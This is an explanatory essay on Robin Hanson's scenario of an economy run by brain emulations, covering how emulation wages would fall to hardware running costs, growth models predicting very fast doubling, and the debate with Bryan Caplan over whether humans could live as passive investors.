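# Humans as Passive Investors in an Economy of Brain Emulations

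## The scenario of emulated workers and retired humans

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the behaviour of a particular person's brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, model how each type of brain cell handles signals, and run the combined model on a fast computer. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has asked since the early 1990s what would happen to the economy if somebody did. He argues that emulations would soon do nearly all paid work, for wages that barely cover the cost of running them. He expects that biological humans would stop working and live on what they own, and that as a group they would be rich and getting richer.

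### How an emulation would work

Hanson usually explains brain emulation by comparing it to moving an old program to a new computer. One way to do this is to watch what the program does, guess how it works and write a new version. Another is to write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one so that it can run the old program. Writing an emulator requires knowing how the old machine works, but not how the program works.

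Emulating a brain means simulating its cells. Hanson told the science writer John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that this requires three technologies: cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and signal-processing models for every kind of brain cell. None is good enough yet, and Hanson guessed that all three would be within roughly a century. The scan would record each cell's location, type and connections. The models would describe how each type of cell changes internally when a signal arrives and what it sends on.

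*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) argues from physics that a brain could be modelled without anyone knowing how it thinks. A brain has a finite number of parts, each part interacts only locally, and brains keep working through small disturbances, so a model that gets each small unit approximately right should give the right behaviour overall. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that non-local effects of quantum gravity matter in the brain, which would invalidate the argument, but Hanson thought this extremely unlikely. The argument shows only that a good enough model exists, and Hanson conceded that finding it might be hard. Early attempts would probably get things like the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, driving the emulated mind mad.

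Hanson leaves aside whether an emulation would be conscious. For the economics it only has to do the job as the original person would.

The builders' ignorance also limits what they can do with finished emulations. In his talk *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes emulations as black boxes. An operator can turn one on or off, copy it, erase it, and run it fast or slow, but cannot combine one person's musical skill with another's memories. This assumption keeps emulations human in their motives and habits, and makes them very close substitutes for human workers. Tools that differ greatly from people tend to leave some tasks that people still do better, but a faster, cheaper copy of a person leaves very few.

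### Copying, speed and deletion

The most important feature of emulations is that they can be copied. Loading an emulation's saved state into blank hardware creates a second worker with the same memories and skills, though the two drift apart as their experiences differ. In an example from Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Hanson's 2016 book, a firm with a thousand openings for programmers can find one very good programmer and copy her a thousand times. All the emulations descended from one person form a copy clan. Training becomes like software development, with a high initial cost and little cost for each additional copy. Because a copy arrives as a trained adult, the workforce can grow as fast as factories can build computers.

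The scenario also needs very few volunteers. In *FTP030*, a Future Thinkers podcast interview, Hanson said that even if most people refused to live as hard-working copies on minimal pay, copies of a few dozen capable people who agreed could fill the entire economy.

A computer can run the same emulation faster or slower. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation experiences 1,000 years of subjective time in one calendar year. Hanson expects the running cost (computer rental, energy, cooling) to rise roughly in proportion to speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. An hour of experienced work would therefore cost about the same at any speed in that range, and a faster worker would deliver it sooner.

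Because running costs fall in proportion to speed, an emulation can retire cheaply by running slowly. Slate Star Codex gives the example of an emulation that costs $100 a year to run at human speed and has $10 in savings. A bond paying 1% would earn it ten cents a year, enough to run at one-thousandth of human speed indefinitely. It would experience about one subjective week every twenty years.

An operator can save an emulation, erase the running version and reload the saved one later, and Hanson expects firms to do this every day. In the talk, Hanson describes a plumber who gets ready for work each morning and splits into a thousand copies. Each copy does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. That copy remembers twenty years of two-hour working days, but across all the copies, the plumber has spent more than 99% of the time at work. Hanson calls the short-lived copies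 "spurs" and predicts that they would think of their ending much as people think of a party they were too drunk to remember. Hanson claims that a competitive economy would select for people with this attitude, not that the attitude is philosophically correct.

### From the 1994 essay to the 2016 book

Hanson wrote the first version over the Christmas holiday of 1993, during the first year of a doctoral programme in social science, to apply the economics he had just learned to a science-fiction idea. He published it the next year in the magazine *Extropy*. He called the emulations "uploads" and started from the premise that designing intelligence from scratch may be one of the hardest problems there is. If so, computers as powerful as a brain would arrive well before anyone could program them to think, and copying existing brains would be the quicker route.

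Hanson's earlier work already contains most of the later argument. Uploads willing to copy themselves drive down wages, including those of ordinary humans, while total wealth rises. People who never upload could stop working and still grow richer, provided they had spread their wealth across many kinds of asset, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, and the uploads repaid the loans. Hanson addressed the danger of a violent takeover by asking why short people do not rise up one night and kill all the tall people, and he recommended integrating uploads into ordinary society as fully as possible.

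The subject then received little attention for about twenty years. Hanson (2016) returned to it in the book *The Age of Em*, which calls an emulation an "em"; a revised paperback with 18% more text followed in 2018. In 1994 Hanson thought that copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job, and left open how long the era would last in calendar time. The book estimates about a thousand successful originals and an era of a year or two. Hanson has kept defending the scenario, arguing on the blog Overcoming Bias that cheap emulations would even take back mental work that computers had already taken over. Hanson (2026) presented the scenario again in *The Age of EM* at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

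### The world the book describes

Hanson's *Introduction* to the book puts many billions of emulations, perhaps trillions, into a few tall, hot, very dense cities. Computer racks fill about half of each city's volume, and pipes for cooling and transport fill the other half. Most emulations have office jobs, and they work and relax in a pleasant virtual reality. They work at least half of their waking hours and can barely afford to exist.

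The typical emulation runs at about 1,000 times human speed, a figure that Hanson gets from two opposing pressures. Obsolescence favours faster emulations. Hanson guesses that the economy doubles about once a month, and jobs change on roughly that timescale, so a worker who wants a whole career in one trade has to fit it into a month, which is about 83 subjective years at 1,000 times human speed. The speed of light limits how fast emulations can usefully run, because signals take time to travel between them. A person takes about a tenth of a second to react. At 1,000 times the speed, that becomes a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light can travel about 15 kilometres and back. Much faster emulations would notice delays when they talked to colleagues across town.

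According to the book, nearly all of these workers descend from the thousand humans best suited to the work. In interviews, such as *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein 2016), Hanson has more often said a few hundred. On either figure, fewer than one living person in a million would have copies in the workforce.

Hanson estimates that this scenario would last a year or two of calendar time, which a typical emulation would experience as one or two thousand years. He bases the estimate on earlier economies. The forager economy doubled roughly every quarter of a million years, the farming economy every thousand and the industrial economy every fifteen, and by his count each era included about seven to ten doublings. If the next economy doubles monthly, ten doublings would take less than a year. Hanson calls the predictions fantastic and admits that they rest on poorly understood regularities in a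 few data points. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, objected at Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim for which Hanson has no extraordinary evidence.

Biological humans live far from these cities, "mostly enjoying a comfortable retirement on their em-economy investments". They all have to retire at once. They begin the era owning all the capital, and Hanson reasons that if the economy doubles every month, so does their capital. This reasoning applies to humans as a group, but many people own little besides their ability to work. According to the talk, they will run out of money and starve without insurance or some sharing arrangement. The forecast covers only the era itself, which lasts one or two calendar years, and Hanson does not claim to know what follows. He also worked out the human part of the scenario less fully than other parts. The book, by its own account,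 mostly ignores humans, and their outcomes are harder to predict because they are at the margin of the new economy.

### How much confidence Hanson claims

In a passage of the book that Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson estimates that the analysis would help people understand at least 30% of possible futures if its key assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they hold. A future could differ from the book in most respects and still be easier to understand because of the analysis, so the 30% is not the probability that the scenario comes true. Hanson told Horgan that the scenario has at least a one percent chance of happening, and Fitch's *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* cites odds below one in a thousand that the forecast is right in every detail. These figures are compatible because each measures something different. Slate Star Codex accepts that Hanson is not explicitly overconfident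 but finds it strange to see such modest odds next to two pages on the swear words of the future.

The scenario depends heavily on its "key assumptions". Emulations have to be possible and cheap, and they have to arrive before other human-level AI. Hanson estimated that ordinary AI was two to four centuries away, based on asking experienced researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years, and the progress of the 2020s has made that estimate very hard to defend. Markets also have to be competitive and regulation light; Hanson describes what would happen if people did the least to avoid it. Finally, Hanson analyses the new economy once it has settled down and says much less about the transition, which could take as little as five years. This gap matters for biological humans because the transition is when they would lose their jobs and when the first fights over ownership would take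 place.

### Wages, capital income and the human share

Suppose a household earns $60,000 a year in wages from a job and owns $200,000 in shares, which pay $10,000 a year in dividends. The dividends are capital income, which comes from owning things rather than from working. If an emulation takes the job, the household has to live on $10,000 a year. If the emulation economy then makes the shares eight times as valuable, and dividends keep pace, the household receives $80,000 a year, more than the $70,000 it used to receive from wages and dividends together. Neighbours who had the same job but no shares lose their whole income and gain nothing from the rise in share values.

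The human share is the fraction of all wealth that biological humans own. It can fall even as they get richer. Suppose humans own everything at the start. If their wealth then grows eightfold while total wealth grows sixteenfold, because emulations have begun to save and invest, the human share falls to 50%.

Hanson's forecast for biological humans thus combines three separate claims:

1. Wages collapse. Competition among copies pushes pay in nearly every job down to about an emulation's running cost. For the emulation this is a subsistence wage, one that only just covers the cost of existing. A biological human cannot live on it, and so earns nothing by working.
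2. Human wealth grows. Capital income more than replaces the lost wages for humans taken together, even as the human share shrinks.
3. Emulations respect human ownership. Nobody carries out an expropriation, that is, takes the owners' property without their consent or fair payment, whether by force or by passing a law.

The three claims need different evidence and can fail separately. Labour economics bears on the first. The second depends on how fast the economy grows and on what people own when that growth begins. The third concerns how a very large, very fast and mostly poor population would behave towards a small, slow and rich one, and evidence for the first two has little bearing on it. If the third claim fails, the household with the $80,000 dividend ends up in the same position as its neighbours.

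## Why theory predicts that emulation wages fall to running costs

Hanson's claim that wages collapse rests on ordinary supply and demand. When a job pays more than it costs to supply another worker, somebody has a reason to supply one, and each extra worker pushes the pay down. The supply of biological humans grows slowly because a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, and for the last two centuries the economy has grown faster than the number of workers. A factory could build the hardware for another emulation in far less than twenty years.

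### The contract lawyer and her copies

In 1994, Hanson illustrated the argument with the example of an emulated contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She is neutral about having copies of herself around. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, so the copy would start with nothing. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living, which depends on whether a contract lawyer's pay covers some minimum standard of living.

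If the pay is well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its computer, repay the loan from its wages and still live acceptably, so nobody has to subsidize it. The lawyer can then make the same calculation for more copies, each of which adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the going rate a little. If she enjoys the copies' company or dislikes the competition, that only changes the income at which she stops making them.

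Other lawyers may stop making copies much sooner, but the rate still falls because the lawyer with the lowest stopping point continues, and clients have no reason to pay anyone else more than they pay her. In the end there are more contract lawyers than before, many of the original ones are out of work, and a large fraction of the profession is descended from her. Hanson adds in a footnote that there must be enough lawyers like her that they cannot conspire to keep their pay high.

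The argument also covers trades that no emulation has yet learned. If the pay exceeds an emulation's minimum by more than the cost of learning the trade, investors can lend copies the money to learn it. Hanson expected delays, because people learn most jobs by working alongside colleagues, and the first emulations' colleagues would mostly be humans working at human speed. Early emulations would also lack good bodies, so they would threaten programmers' jobs before janitors'. These delays would slow the fall in wages, but wages would still fall to running costs.

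### The wage formula

In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said that the wage for each type of job eventually falls to the sum of three costs: the cost of renting and running the computer, the cost of training an emulation for the job divided by the number of trained copies, and "whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete". The extra payoff matters because a copy clan without competitors in its trade could charge more, and a rival will pay to enter only if it expects to earn something.

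The following figures are invented. Suppose an emulation costs $2,000 a year to run, training for a job costs $10 million, each trained copy works for ten years, and it takes $500 a year to attract a rival. Ignoring interest, the wage depends on how many copies share the training cost:

| Trained copies | Running cost per year | Training cost per copy per year | Extra to attract a rival | Annual wage |
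|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $2,000 | $10 | $500 | $2,510 |
| 1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $3,500 |
| 10 | $2,000 | $100,000 | $500 | $102,500 |

A biological human who wants one of the 100,000 jobs has to accept about $2,510 a year, which would not cover food and rent in a rich country. Training that costs $200,000 would add $5,000 a year to the human's expenses over a forty-year career, about twice the emulation's wage.

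The bottom row is the exception. When training is very expensive and there are only a few jobs, the wage has to be high, and a human who already has the training could earn it. This would help very few people, since the wage is high only because there are so few jobs. The high wage also might not last, because the clan can save a trained copy and load it again for the next ten-year career, which spreads the $10 million training cost over more workers.

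The result depends on the running cost. If an emulation cost $200,000 a year to run, it would take only the best-paid jobs, and most people would keep their wages. Hanson assumes that computers become cheap and keep getting cheaper. In the growth model in his *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first raise human wages by making workers more productive. Later they replace the workers, and wages can then fall as fast as computer prices.

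In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once developers have scanned a thousand humans whose emulations compete for jobs and found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. In the example above, that means at most about $8,000. In a passage that Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson argues that most of today's premiums for being clever, healthy or good-looking would disappear, because a clan can copy a brilliant worker as easily as a mediocre one. Employers would still have to cover the cost of training. They would also hire more lawyers relative to janitors than they do now, since lawyers would no longer cost much more.

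### Why the refusal of most people makes little difference

Few people today would work hard for a bare subsistence wage. Hanson addressed this in 1994 by distinguishing two floors under wages. Wages reach the floor set by values when almost no capable emulation thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. They reach the floor set by subsistence when a lower standard of living would reduce emulations' productivity so much that they could not afford even that standard. If values stayed as they are, wages would stop at the floor set by values, well above running cost.

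Hanson expects wages to keep falling even if most emulations stop making copies as pay drops. The few who continue soon make up most of the workforce, and their copies, unlike human children, inherit their attitudes almost exactly. The typical worker therefore comes to accept low pay even if no individual changes their mind. Lenders speed this up by preferring to finance capable people who accept low pay, because they are the most likely to repay.

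Pay falls further when emulations are willing to work as short-lived copies called spurs. In the io9 interview, Hanson calculated that a copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs only a third as much hardware per hour of work as one that then rests for sixteen. It can therefore charge about a third as much.

Hanson expected the most successful lineages to be those that earn the highest long-run return on their spending, including spending on leisure. Selection would therefore eliminate spending that adds nothing to output, rather than favour poverty for its own sake. An emulation that made copies just because it liked company would have many copies for a while, but its lineage would then shrink relative to others.

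Caplan's objection at Econlib (2016) ends up supporting the wage prediction. He asked why employers who can choose anyone would not copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He meant this as a criticism of the book's picture of emulation society, which relies on emulations behaving like typical humans, but such workers would accept even lower pay. In another Econlib post, Caplan agreed that pay for humans and machines alike would fall to machine subsistence, because the machines would be cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for people.

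Among eight billion people, the few dozen volunteers that Hanson's argument requires would very likely come forward. Lenders, governments and rival clans are less certain to let them copy themselves freely.

### What could keep wages higher

For biological humans to support themselves by working, emulation pay would have to stay above the human cost of living, which in the example is many times an emulation's running cost.

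Copy clans might restrict their own numbers. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some would centralise decisions about copying, much as a software company controls its licences, to recover the cost of training. But a clan that controls one person's copies still has to compete with other clans that can do the same job. *Boost For Being Best*, a post on Hanson's blog, gives an example in which the two best clans in a trade cooperate completely on wages while competing with the third best. The best clan gets 30 minutes of extra leisure a day instead of 20, and the second best gets 10 instead of none. Overall, Hanson estimates that the best workers could take two to six extra minutes of leisure per hour of work. That would help the emulations, but not a human who needed pay to be ten times higher. To raise pay that much, a cartel would have to include almost every capable clan, and a copy that faced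 deletion for lack of work would have a strong reason to break its rules.

Hanson accepts that a minimum wage would raise pay where the law applied, but he expects employers to evade it by running hidden copies, and to try harder the further the legal wage rose above the market wage. Places with such laws would also lose business to places without them. Minimum wages already seem to encourage automation. Fortune (2026) reported evidence for this from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. It also described German research on the minimum wage introduced there in 2015, which found that plants with many manual workers doing simple, routine tasks were the most likely to respond by adopting robots. A minimum wage for humans alone would push employers towards emulations in the same way. If the law covered emulations too, lawmakers would have to decide whether to count hours in calendar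 or subjective time. Even at equal pay, many employers would prefer a copy of one of the world's best workers.

Limits on copying would directly address the cause of falling wages. Hanson concedes that strong global coordination could keep emulations scarce, but he thinks it would require surveillance that is hard to manage. In 1994 he noted that people could evade a ban by copying in secret, perhaps using encryption, or by moving to permissive countries. Permissive countries look like the greater threat to a ban, because billions of workers need enormous amounts of power and cooling, which are hard to hide, so secret copying would probably stay small. A single country that allowed copying could grow very fast. If it began with 1% of world output and doubled every month, as Hanson expects of the emulation economy, it would overtake the rest of the world within seven months. If growth were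 much slower, other governments would have years to respond, and a ban might hold.

Some customers might insist on human workers. Handmade goods already sell at a premium, a point in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) that a reader's summary of the same title (2020) applies to future work. Hanson predicts that rich people would keep human servants as status symbols. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model "nostalgic jobs" such as priest, judge and lawmaker, which a society keeps for humans although machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, human wages keep rising in the model. Reserving the jobs loses little output at first, but in their simulation the loss eventually approaches everything the economy could have produced. Korinek and Suh also doubt that all such jobs would last, because people may find it hard to defend human judges once machines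 are demonstrably fairer, and a robot priest may become hard to tell from a human one.

Emulations would be better placed than other machines to take these jobs. A patient who wants a therapist with human sympathy could see an emulation of a very sympathetic therapist. The remaining demand would be for a biological body as such, as with the status-symbol servant. Most of that demand would come from biological humans, who would pay out of their capital income. Such jobs could spread human wealth more widely, but only if that wealth already existed.

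### Horses, servants and comparative advantage

Bostrom, a philosopher, compares human workers with horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful, and then cars and tractors replaced them. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide, summarises the lesson for wages. Machines have long complemented human labour and raised its pay, but at some point they become substitutes, and human labour then earns about what the substitute costs. The comparison works well for wages but badly for total income, because horses owned nothing. In Bostrom's version, capital earns all the income and the humans who own it become very rich.

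The same guide quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who takes a different view, that "smart machines will always be complements and not substitutes". Cowen had listened to a doctor whose work sounded more like that of a therapist, friend and motivational coach, and he expected people to keep that role. He also expected people who work well with machines to become very rich and to employ others in roles like personal servants, who would also earn a fair amount. This may be a good forecast for machines with abilities unlike ours, but it is hard to apply to emulations, because an emulated doctor would be as good a friend and coach as the original.

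Two recent papers examine how long human work might last even when machines complement it. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), workers produce the data that trains their replacements, and wages can level off because human and machine tasks complement each other. A brain scan would be an extreme case of such data, since it captures all of a worker's skills at once. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines physical tasks, which are easy for people but require a lot of computation. In its main example, these tasks keep humans employed through a long transition, but labour's share of income falls to zero by year 100. The transition would probably be shorter with emulations, because the scan would include the original's ability to see and move, and the remaining obstacle would be the price of a good robot body.

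Cowen also appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) replies that the principle guarantees gains from trade, but not that the weaker party can live on them. Suppose an emulation charges $1 an hour and a human takes twice as long to do the same work. An employer would hire the human at any wage below 50 cents an hour, so the human can always find a job, but the pay won't cover food.

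### When full automation lowers wages

Economists have recently built several models of what happens to wages when machines can do all human work. Most of them are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) writes the basic relationship as

Y = A·F(K, L + M)

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and tools, L is human labour, and M is machines that can do everything a human can. Emulations fit M almost by definition. Because M simply adds to L, building more machines affects wages in the same way as adding more people. That lowers wages if the other things workers need do not keep up.

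Studies of present-day economies suggest that automation need not lower wages, but they give little reassurance about emulations, because today's machines replace only some tasks. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that further automation would raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, even as workers' share of output fell. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages fall only if AI and labour are much closer substitutes than existing estimates suggest, as emulations and labour would be.

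In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for a long time and then suddenly collapse. Production consists of many tasks that complement one another, and machines gradually become able to do more of them. At first this raises wages, because plentiful capital does the automated tasks and scarce workers do the rest. Later, workers crowd into the few tasks left, and wages fall. In one illustration, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks. From about 83% onwards, they fall by around 85%. Once machines can do every task, output is simply A(K + L), and an extra worker adds no more output than an extra unit of capital.

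In their model, wages don't collapse if human work has no upper limit of complexity, so that enough tasks always remain too hard to automate. Emulations remove this protection if they can do whatever their originals could, because no human task would then be too complex for them.

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that even full automation need not lower wages, and that Korinek and Suh's method for working out how low they would go is arbitrary. In one of Trammell's examples, people can use capital either as equipment for workers or to build robots that replace workers. If a robot takes a lot of capital compared with a worker's usual equipment, the extra output pays for more equipment per worker, and wages rise. If robots are cheap, wages fall. The wage is

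w = (α/R)^α · (1 − α)^(1 − α)

where α measures how much equipment contributes to output, and R is the number of human-equivalent robots that one unit of effective capital can provide. Setting α at one third, robots that are a thousand times cheaper reduce the wage to a tenth of its previous level.

The fall is much smaller than the drop in the robots' price, because the cost of renting hardware depends on both its price and the return its owner could earn elsewhere. In this example, hardware becomes a thousand times cheaper while the return on capital rises a hundredfold, so the rent falls only tenfold. Likewise, the running cost of emulations, and so the wage, would fall more slowly than computer prices if capital had very profitable uses elsewhere. Hanson's formula would still hold, but whether a human could live on the wage would also depend on how cheap emulations are compared with the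 equipment that workers use, and on the price of food and housing.

Barnett's argument depends on the scarcity of resources that investment cannot expand. Suppose output depends on labour, capital and land, with invented exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If labour grows a thousandfold while capital and land stay fixed, the wage falls by about 94%. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage only halves, and better technology could easily make up the difference. Barnett finds both cases plausible at different times. In the early years, computers may multiply faster than railways and factories. In the long run, technology approaches physical limits while land and energy remain scarce, so the floor under wages would be the cost of the energy needed to run a machine, which may be less than the cost of feeding a human. Barnett guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below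 subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100, though those odds are for AGI in general. Emulations as Hanson describes them would put downward pressure on wages quickly, since an economy that doubles every month grows a thousandfold in ten months.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches almost the same formula as Hanson from a different starting point. In the long run, a worker earns at most the value of the computing power needed to replicate the work. Restrepo predicts that labour's share of income falls to zero, whereas Hanson expects wages' share to rise. They differ mostly because Hanson counts an emulation's pay as wages, while Restrepo counts what machines earn as income from computing.

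Restrepo also finds, more hopefully, that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, total human wages will be at least as high as before AGI. Humans could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as they used to, so an efficient economy cannot value their work at less than it did before. Restrepo notes that this argument fails when production needs other scarce resources, because people in the zone would have to outbid the owners of computers for them. Even then, the sum of wages and returns on land and other scarce resources rises. A human who owned a farm could still live from it, but one who had to rent the land would have to match what the owners of computers were willing to pay.

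## What growth models say about output and human income

If wages fall to the cost of running an emulation, biological humans have to live on capital income. How well they live depends on how fast output grows and how much of it they own. Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* estimates that growth. It adapts the standard textbook model of long-run growth to include machines that can replace human workers, such as brain emulations. Hanson chose most of the assumptions to keep the estimates conservative.

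### Hanson's growth model

The model starts from a production function:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is yearly output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including buildings, tools and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. Hanson assumes the three exponents add to less than one, so doubling all three inputs less than doubles output.

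Machine workers enter through labour, which is the sum of human labour H and machine labour U:

L = H + U

Ordinary computers make human workers more productive, while machine workers compete with them. People can consume output or invest it:

Y = C + K′ + P · (M′ + U′)

C is consumption, the primes mark yearly additions to each stock, and P is the price of computer hardware, which is the same whether the hardware does ordinary computing or runs a worker.

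An investor buys a computer only if it earns the interest the money could earn elsewhere, plus enough to cover the value it loses as newer computers get cheaper. If the interest rate is i and computer prices fall at a rate p, a computer with price P has to earn (i + p) · P a year. At 5% interest, a $1,000 computer that loses 35% of its value a year has to earn about $400.

While hardware is expensive, nobody builds machine workers, and human wages rise with output per person. Once machine workers pay for themselves, investors keep adding them until hardware that runs a worker earns the same as hardware that does ordinary computing. From then on, the yearly wage is (i + p) · P, where i is the interest rate, p is the yearly rate at which computer prices fall, and P is the price of the computer that runs one worker. If i and p stay steady, wages fall exactly as fast as computer prices. When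 the price of that computer falls from $1,000 to $500, a job that paid $400 a year pays $200.

### From 4.3% to 45% a year

To find the growth rate of output, g, write a for the growth rate of technology and h for the growth rate of the human population. The production function then gives

g = a + α · (growth of L) + β · (growth of K) + γ · (growth of M)

With a constant interest rate, investors expand ordinary capital as fast as output, so K grows at g. Computers also get cheaper, so investors buy more of them for the same money, and M grows at g + p. Before machine workers exist, labour grows only as fast as the population. Putting these rates into the equation and solving for g gives

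g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

After machine workers arrive, factories can make labour too, so labour also grows at g + p. The equation becomes

g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

In his example, Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 0.347. He also calculates a case in which customers insist on humans for some services, so human-only jobs keep an exponent of 0.05.

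| | No machine workers | Machine workers, some human-only jobs | Machine workers in every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the fraction | 0.0207 | 0.0870 | 0.1036 |
| Bottom of the fraction | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Growth per year | 4.3% | 31% | 45% |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 27 months | 18 months |

The top of the fraction that gives the growth rate rises fivefold because labour now gets cheaper as fast as computers do. The bottom roughly halves because the economy can reinvest output in labour as well as in other capital. Together, these two changes raise growth about tenfold. The number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, much faster than output, so output per worker halves every two years.

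Nearly all of the extra growth depends on computer prices continuing to fall. If they stopped falling, p would be zero, and growth with machine workers in every job would be 0.01 / 0.23, or 4.3%, the same as before machine workers arrived.

The result is also sensitive to the exponents. Hanson found that raising all three by a fifth, while lowering technology growth to keep the pre-machine growth rate the same, cuts the doubling time to less than six months. In another version, where technology improves with production experience, shifting less than 4% of labour's contribution from humans to machines cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and a slightly larger shift makes growth accelerate without limit. Because such small changes alter the results so much, the model is better evidence that growth could rise sharply than for any particular rate.

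In the simple model, the economy switches from no machine workers to machine workers everywhere. Hanson therefore added a version with a continuous range of jobs, in which computers first take those where humans have the smallest advantage. The growth results still hold, and the transition is still quick. If the human advantage is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th, computers could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years, provided that output per person grew by 22% a year over that period.

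### The condition on human ownership

According to the paper, income per human can rise rapidly while wages collapse "if humans retain a constant fraction of capital". In the example, the economy grows 45% a year, so under that condition income per human would grow by about 43.5% a year after subtracting population growth.

The model assumes this condition without showing that it would hold. Its equations track how much capital exists but not who owns it. Output would grow at the same rate whether machine workers saved part of their pay to buy shares or a few thousand families owned everything. In *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, a mailing list post, Hanson (1998) wrote that the results would be the same whether or not the machines were slaves. That is true of wages and growth, but slavery would change who receives the income left after expenses.

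Humans also don't need a constant fraction of income to keep their own income steady. Leaving population growth aside, they only need their share to halve no faster than the economy doubles. At 45% growth, they could lose about a third of their share every year and still have the same income per head. At today's growth rates, they could lose only about 3% a year. Fast growth would therefore protect human owners against a good deal of bad luck and bad management, though not against expropriation. Hanson no longer relies on a constant fraction. In his Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says the book estimates that the fraction of income humans control would fall slowly.

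### Why the book expects monthly doubling

*The Age of Em* uses a doubling time of one month, about eighteen times faster than the paper's main example. Hanson bases this on two rough estimates.

The first is how quickly factories could reproduce their own equipment. According to a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, today's machine shops and factories take about one to three months to produce machines equal in quantity, quality and value to those they contain. Engineers had also sketched systems that would copy themselves almost completely in six to twelve months. Another passage, quoted at Econlib, describes a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. The printer could copy itself in a week if the other half took as long, or in five weeks if it took ten times as long. Hanson expects further innovation to shorten these times.

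The second estimate comes from past jumps in growth. If the next era speeds up by about as much as farming and industry did, the economy would double every week to every month. Hanson's rounded doubling times for earlier eras give a slower range of about three weeks to three months. Both ranges generalise from only two jumps. The method also has a poor record on timing. The 2001 paper cites an earlier projection by Hanson from the same kind of data, whose median forecast was that the world economy would shift to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025. The paper called the uncertainty large, and 2025 passed without such a shift.

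### Caplan's objection

Caplan called the idea of the economy doubling monthly the book's "single craziest claim". In an Econlib post, he argued that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow such growth. Zoning rules alone might be enough to slow it, natural resources and locations would run short, and humans would have to do any crucial task that emulations were bad at, at human speed. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's growth rate. In another Econlib post, he wrote that the world economy would never double in a year, let alone a month.

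Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that a sceptic could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed both eras, but people eventually overcame them. He expects the same here, because a city or nation that removed its obstacles first might quickly dominate the world.

Caplan answered that each further speed-up runs into new obstacles, so monthly doubling would require overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". He was willing to give emulations a 1% chance of arriving within a century. If they did arrive, he thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that they would make the economy double every month, and he predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson pointed out that growth rates have already twice jumped more than fiftyfold. He added that Caplan seemed to accept that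 standard models predict much faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. Caplan did not dispute the models' arithmetic, but thought Hanson was applying them mechanically to a situation they were never designed for.

A probability of one in a million is very hard to justify for a kind of event that has happened twice. But Caplan makes a good point about bottlenecks. Hanson's replication times describe machine shops and printers, while an economy also has to reproduce its power stations, mines and buildings.

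### How fast a whole economy can copy itself

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast the economy could grow if machines replaced all workers. Binder started with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, added the robots and computers needed to replace all workers, and calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself with 2017 production methods. Physical output could double about once a year. If people consumed half of the output instead of reinvesting it, doubling would take 20 months. Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories are of little use without extra workers, so it consumes about four fifths of what it produces.

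Binder gets a doubling time close to Hanson's 18 months from nearly opposite assumptions. Hanson assumes that computers get steadily cheaper and that everything has diminishing returns. Binder assumes that technology stays fixed but that doubling all inputs doubles output. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) also estimates that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. All three estimates require machines to do all the work, as emulations with good robot bodies could. Caplan's claim that the economy can never double in a year therefore looks doubtful if emulations exist.

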